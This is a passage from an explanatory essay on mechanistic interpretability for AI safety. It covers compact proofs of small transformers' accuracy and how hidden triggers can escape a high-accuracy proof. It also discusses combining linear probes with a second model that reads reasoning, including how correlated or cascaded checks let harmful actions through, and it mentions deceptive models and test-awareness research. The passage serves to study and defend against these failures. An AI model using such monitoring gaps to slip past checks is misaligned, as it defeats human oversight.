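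Finding a suspect mechanism is the easiest of these because a correct finding is useful even if the researcher understands little else about the network. One participant in the wider debate suggested that an audit for deception might require explaining only 0.0001% of a network. That would be enough only if the auditor knew where to look.

The finding also has to be real. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda mentions a model that seemed to be acting to preserve itself but turned out to be confused. He sees interpretability as a promising way to find possible explanations for strange behaviour, which researchers can then check by other means. The first explanation then doesn't have to be as reliable, because a wrong one wastes time but need not lead to a wrong conclusion.

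Removing a behaviour requires a more complete explanation. If the editor removes only one route, another can take over, as with the OR gate and the IOI backup heads. The editor therefore has to remove a blocking set, which is a set of components that together block every route.

A faithfulness score therefore doesn't show whether an edit will work. A better test is to remove the parts from the full network and measure both what remains and any damage to useful abilities. Masiak and colleagues could run this test on their planted response only because they knew the trigger.

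To certify that a behaviour is absent, researchers need to rule it out on all relevant inputs, however rare. Even a certified circuit is guaranteed to match the network only over a region of inputs, and researchers would still have to show that the circuit is safe there.

A proof also needs a precise definition of the behaviour. "Never outputs this string" is easy to define mathematically, but "never deceives the user" is much harder. The proof would apply only to the weights it was made for, so further training would require a new one.

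### Measuring the missing part with compact proofs

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses proofs to measure how much an explanation covers. The paper proves lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers trained to output the largest number in a list.

The most direct way to prove how accurate a network is is to run it on every possible input. If each input is a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, there are about 16.8 million inputs, so a computer can check them all. This gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the network. It is also impossible for a language model, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of just ten tokens.

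A compact proof uses an explanation to handle many inputs at once. For example, if a head always attends most strongly to the largest number, the proof does not need to check every arrangement of the smaller ones. If the explanation leaves out part of the network, the proof has to assume that this part harms the answer as much as its weights allow.

Suppose the network is right on every list. According to the explanation, the right answer scores 6 points higher than the next-best answer on 60% of lists and 3 points higher on the other 40%. Five unexplained terms could each reduce this lead by up to 1 point, so the proof has to allow for a reduction of 5 points. It can guarantee the right answer only where the lead is 6 points, so it proves an accuracy of at least 60%. This bound is 40 percentage points below the true accuracy because the five terms are unexplained.

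If the researchers then worked out that three of the terms never reduce the lead, only the other two could. The lead would then shrink by at most 2 points, and the proof would cover every list. An explanation that only named the three terms would not be enough, because the proof depends on what they do.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 small transformers. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle they identify is that small errors with no apparent structure accumulate. These errors may largely cancel out, as the five terms in the example might, but a proof that cannot establish this has to add up their worst cases, and the total quickly becomes too large to be useful.

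This cautious approach suits a safety guarantee because it doesn't assume that the unexplained part is harmless. But a loose bound doesn't show that the unexplained part contains anything harmful. The bound may be loose because the explanation is poor, or because the proof uses a crude estimate of what a well-understood part can do.

A proof of high accuracy can also miss a hidden trigger. If a proof guarantees the right answer on 99.9% of the 16.8 million lists, it still allows about 16,800 errors. To rule out a trigger, the proof has to cover every input or bound what can happen in the remaining cases.

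### Interpretability as one safeguard among several

Nanda doubts that any current method can provide highly reliable safeguards for superintelligent systems, by which he means roughly a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He recommends combining imperfect checks instead. One is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to detect something specific in a model's activations. Another is a second model that reads the first model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions.

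The benefit of using both checks depends on whether they miss the same cases. Suppose a probe misses 20% of harmful actions and the second model misses 10%. If both examine every action and their errors are independent, 2% of harmful actions get past both. If the probe also misses every harmful action that the second model misses, 10% get past both, the same as without the probe.

Nanda suggests that a developer could save money by running the cheap probe on everything and using the second model only when the probe raises an alarm. A harmful action is then caught only if both checks flag it. If the checks catch 80% and 90% of harmful actions and their errors are independent, together they miss 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28%. It is therefore better for the probe to raise too many alarms than too few.

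In a later talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) described how his team had moved from trying to understand models completely to work that they can test on current models through tasks linked to concrete safety goals. He drew on Anthropic's research into whether Claude Sonnet could detect that it was being tested. In that research, simple steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's activations, was more effective than complex methods. Researchers can judge steering by its effect on behaviour without first explaining the rest of the model, but its success doesn't show that they have found every part involved.

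*The Story So Far*, an overview of interpretability techniques, describes a similar change across the field, in which researchers abandoned the hope that any single technique would be enough, even one based on full understanding. Its list of techniques traces back to the system card (a developer's report on how it tested a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in 2026. The list starts with linear probes, which can help detect known problems but are less suited to finding unknown ones, because someone has to choose what each probe should detect.

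Barez and colleagues ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They argue that behavioural methods, such as training on human feedback and trying to provoke bad behaviour, are not robust against deceptive models. But they say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable or sufficient for the failures that behavioural methods handle badly. They list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of interpretability. A developer who treated a search that found nothing as proof of safety might cancel other tests that would have found a problem.
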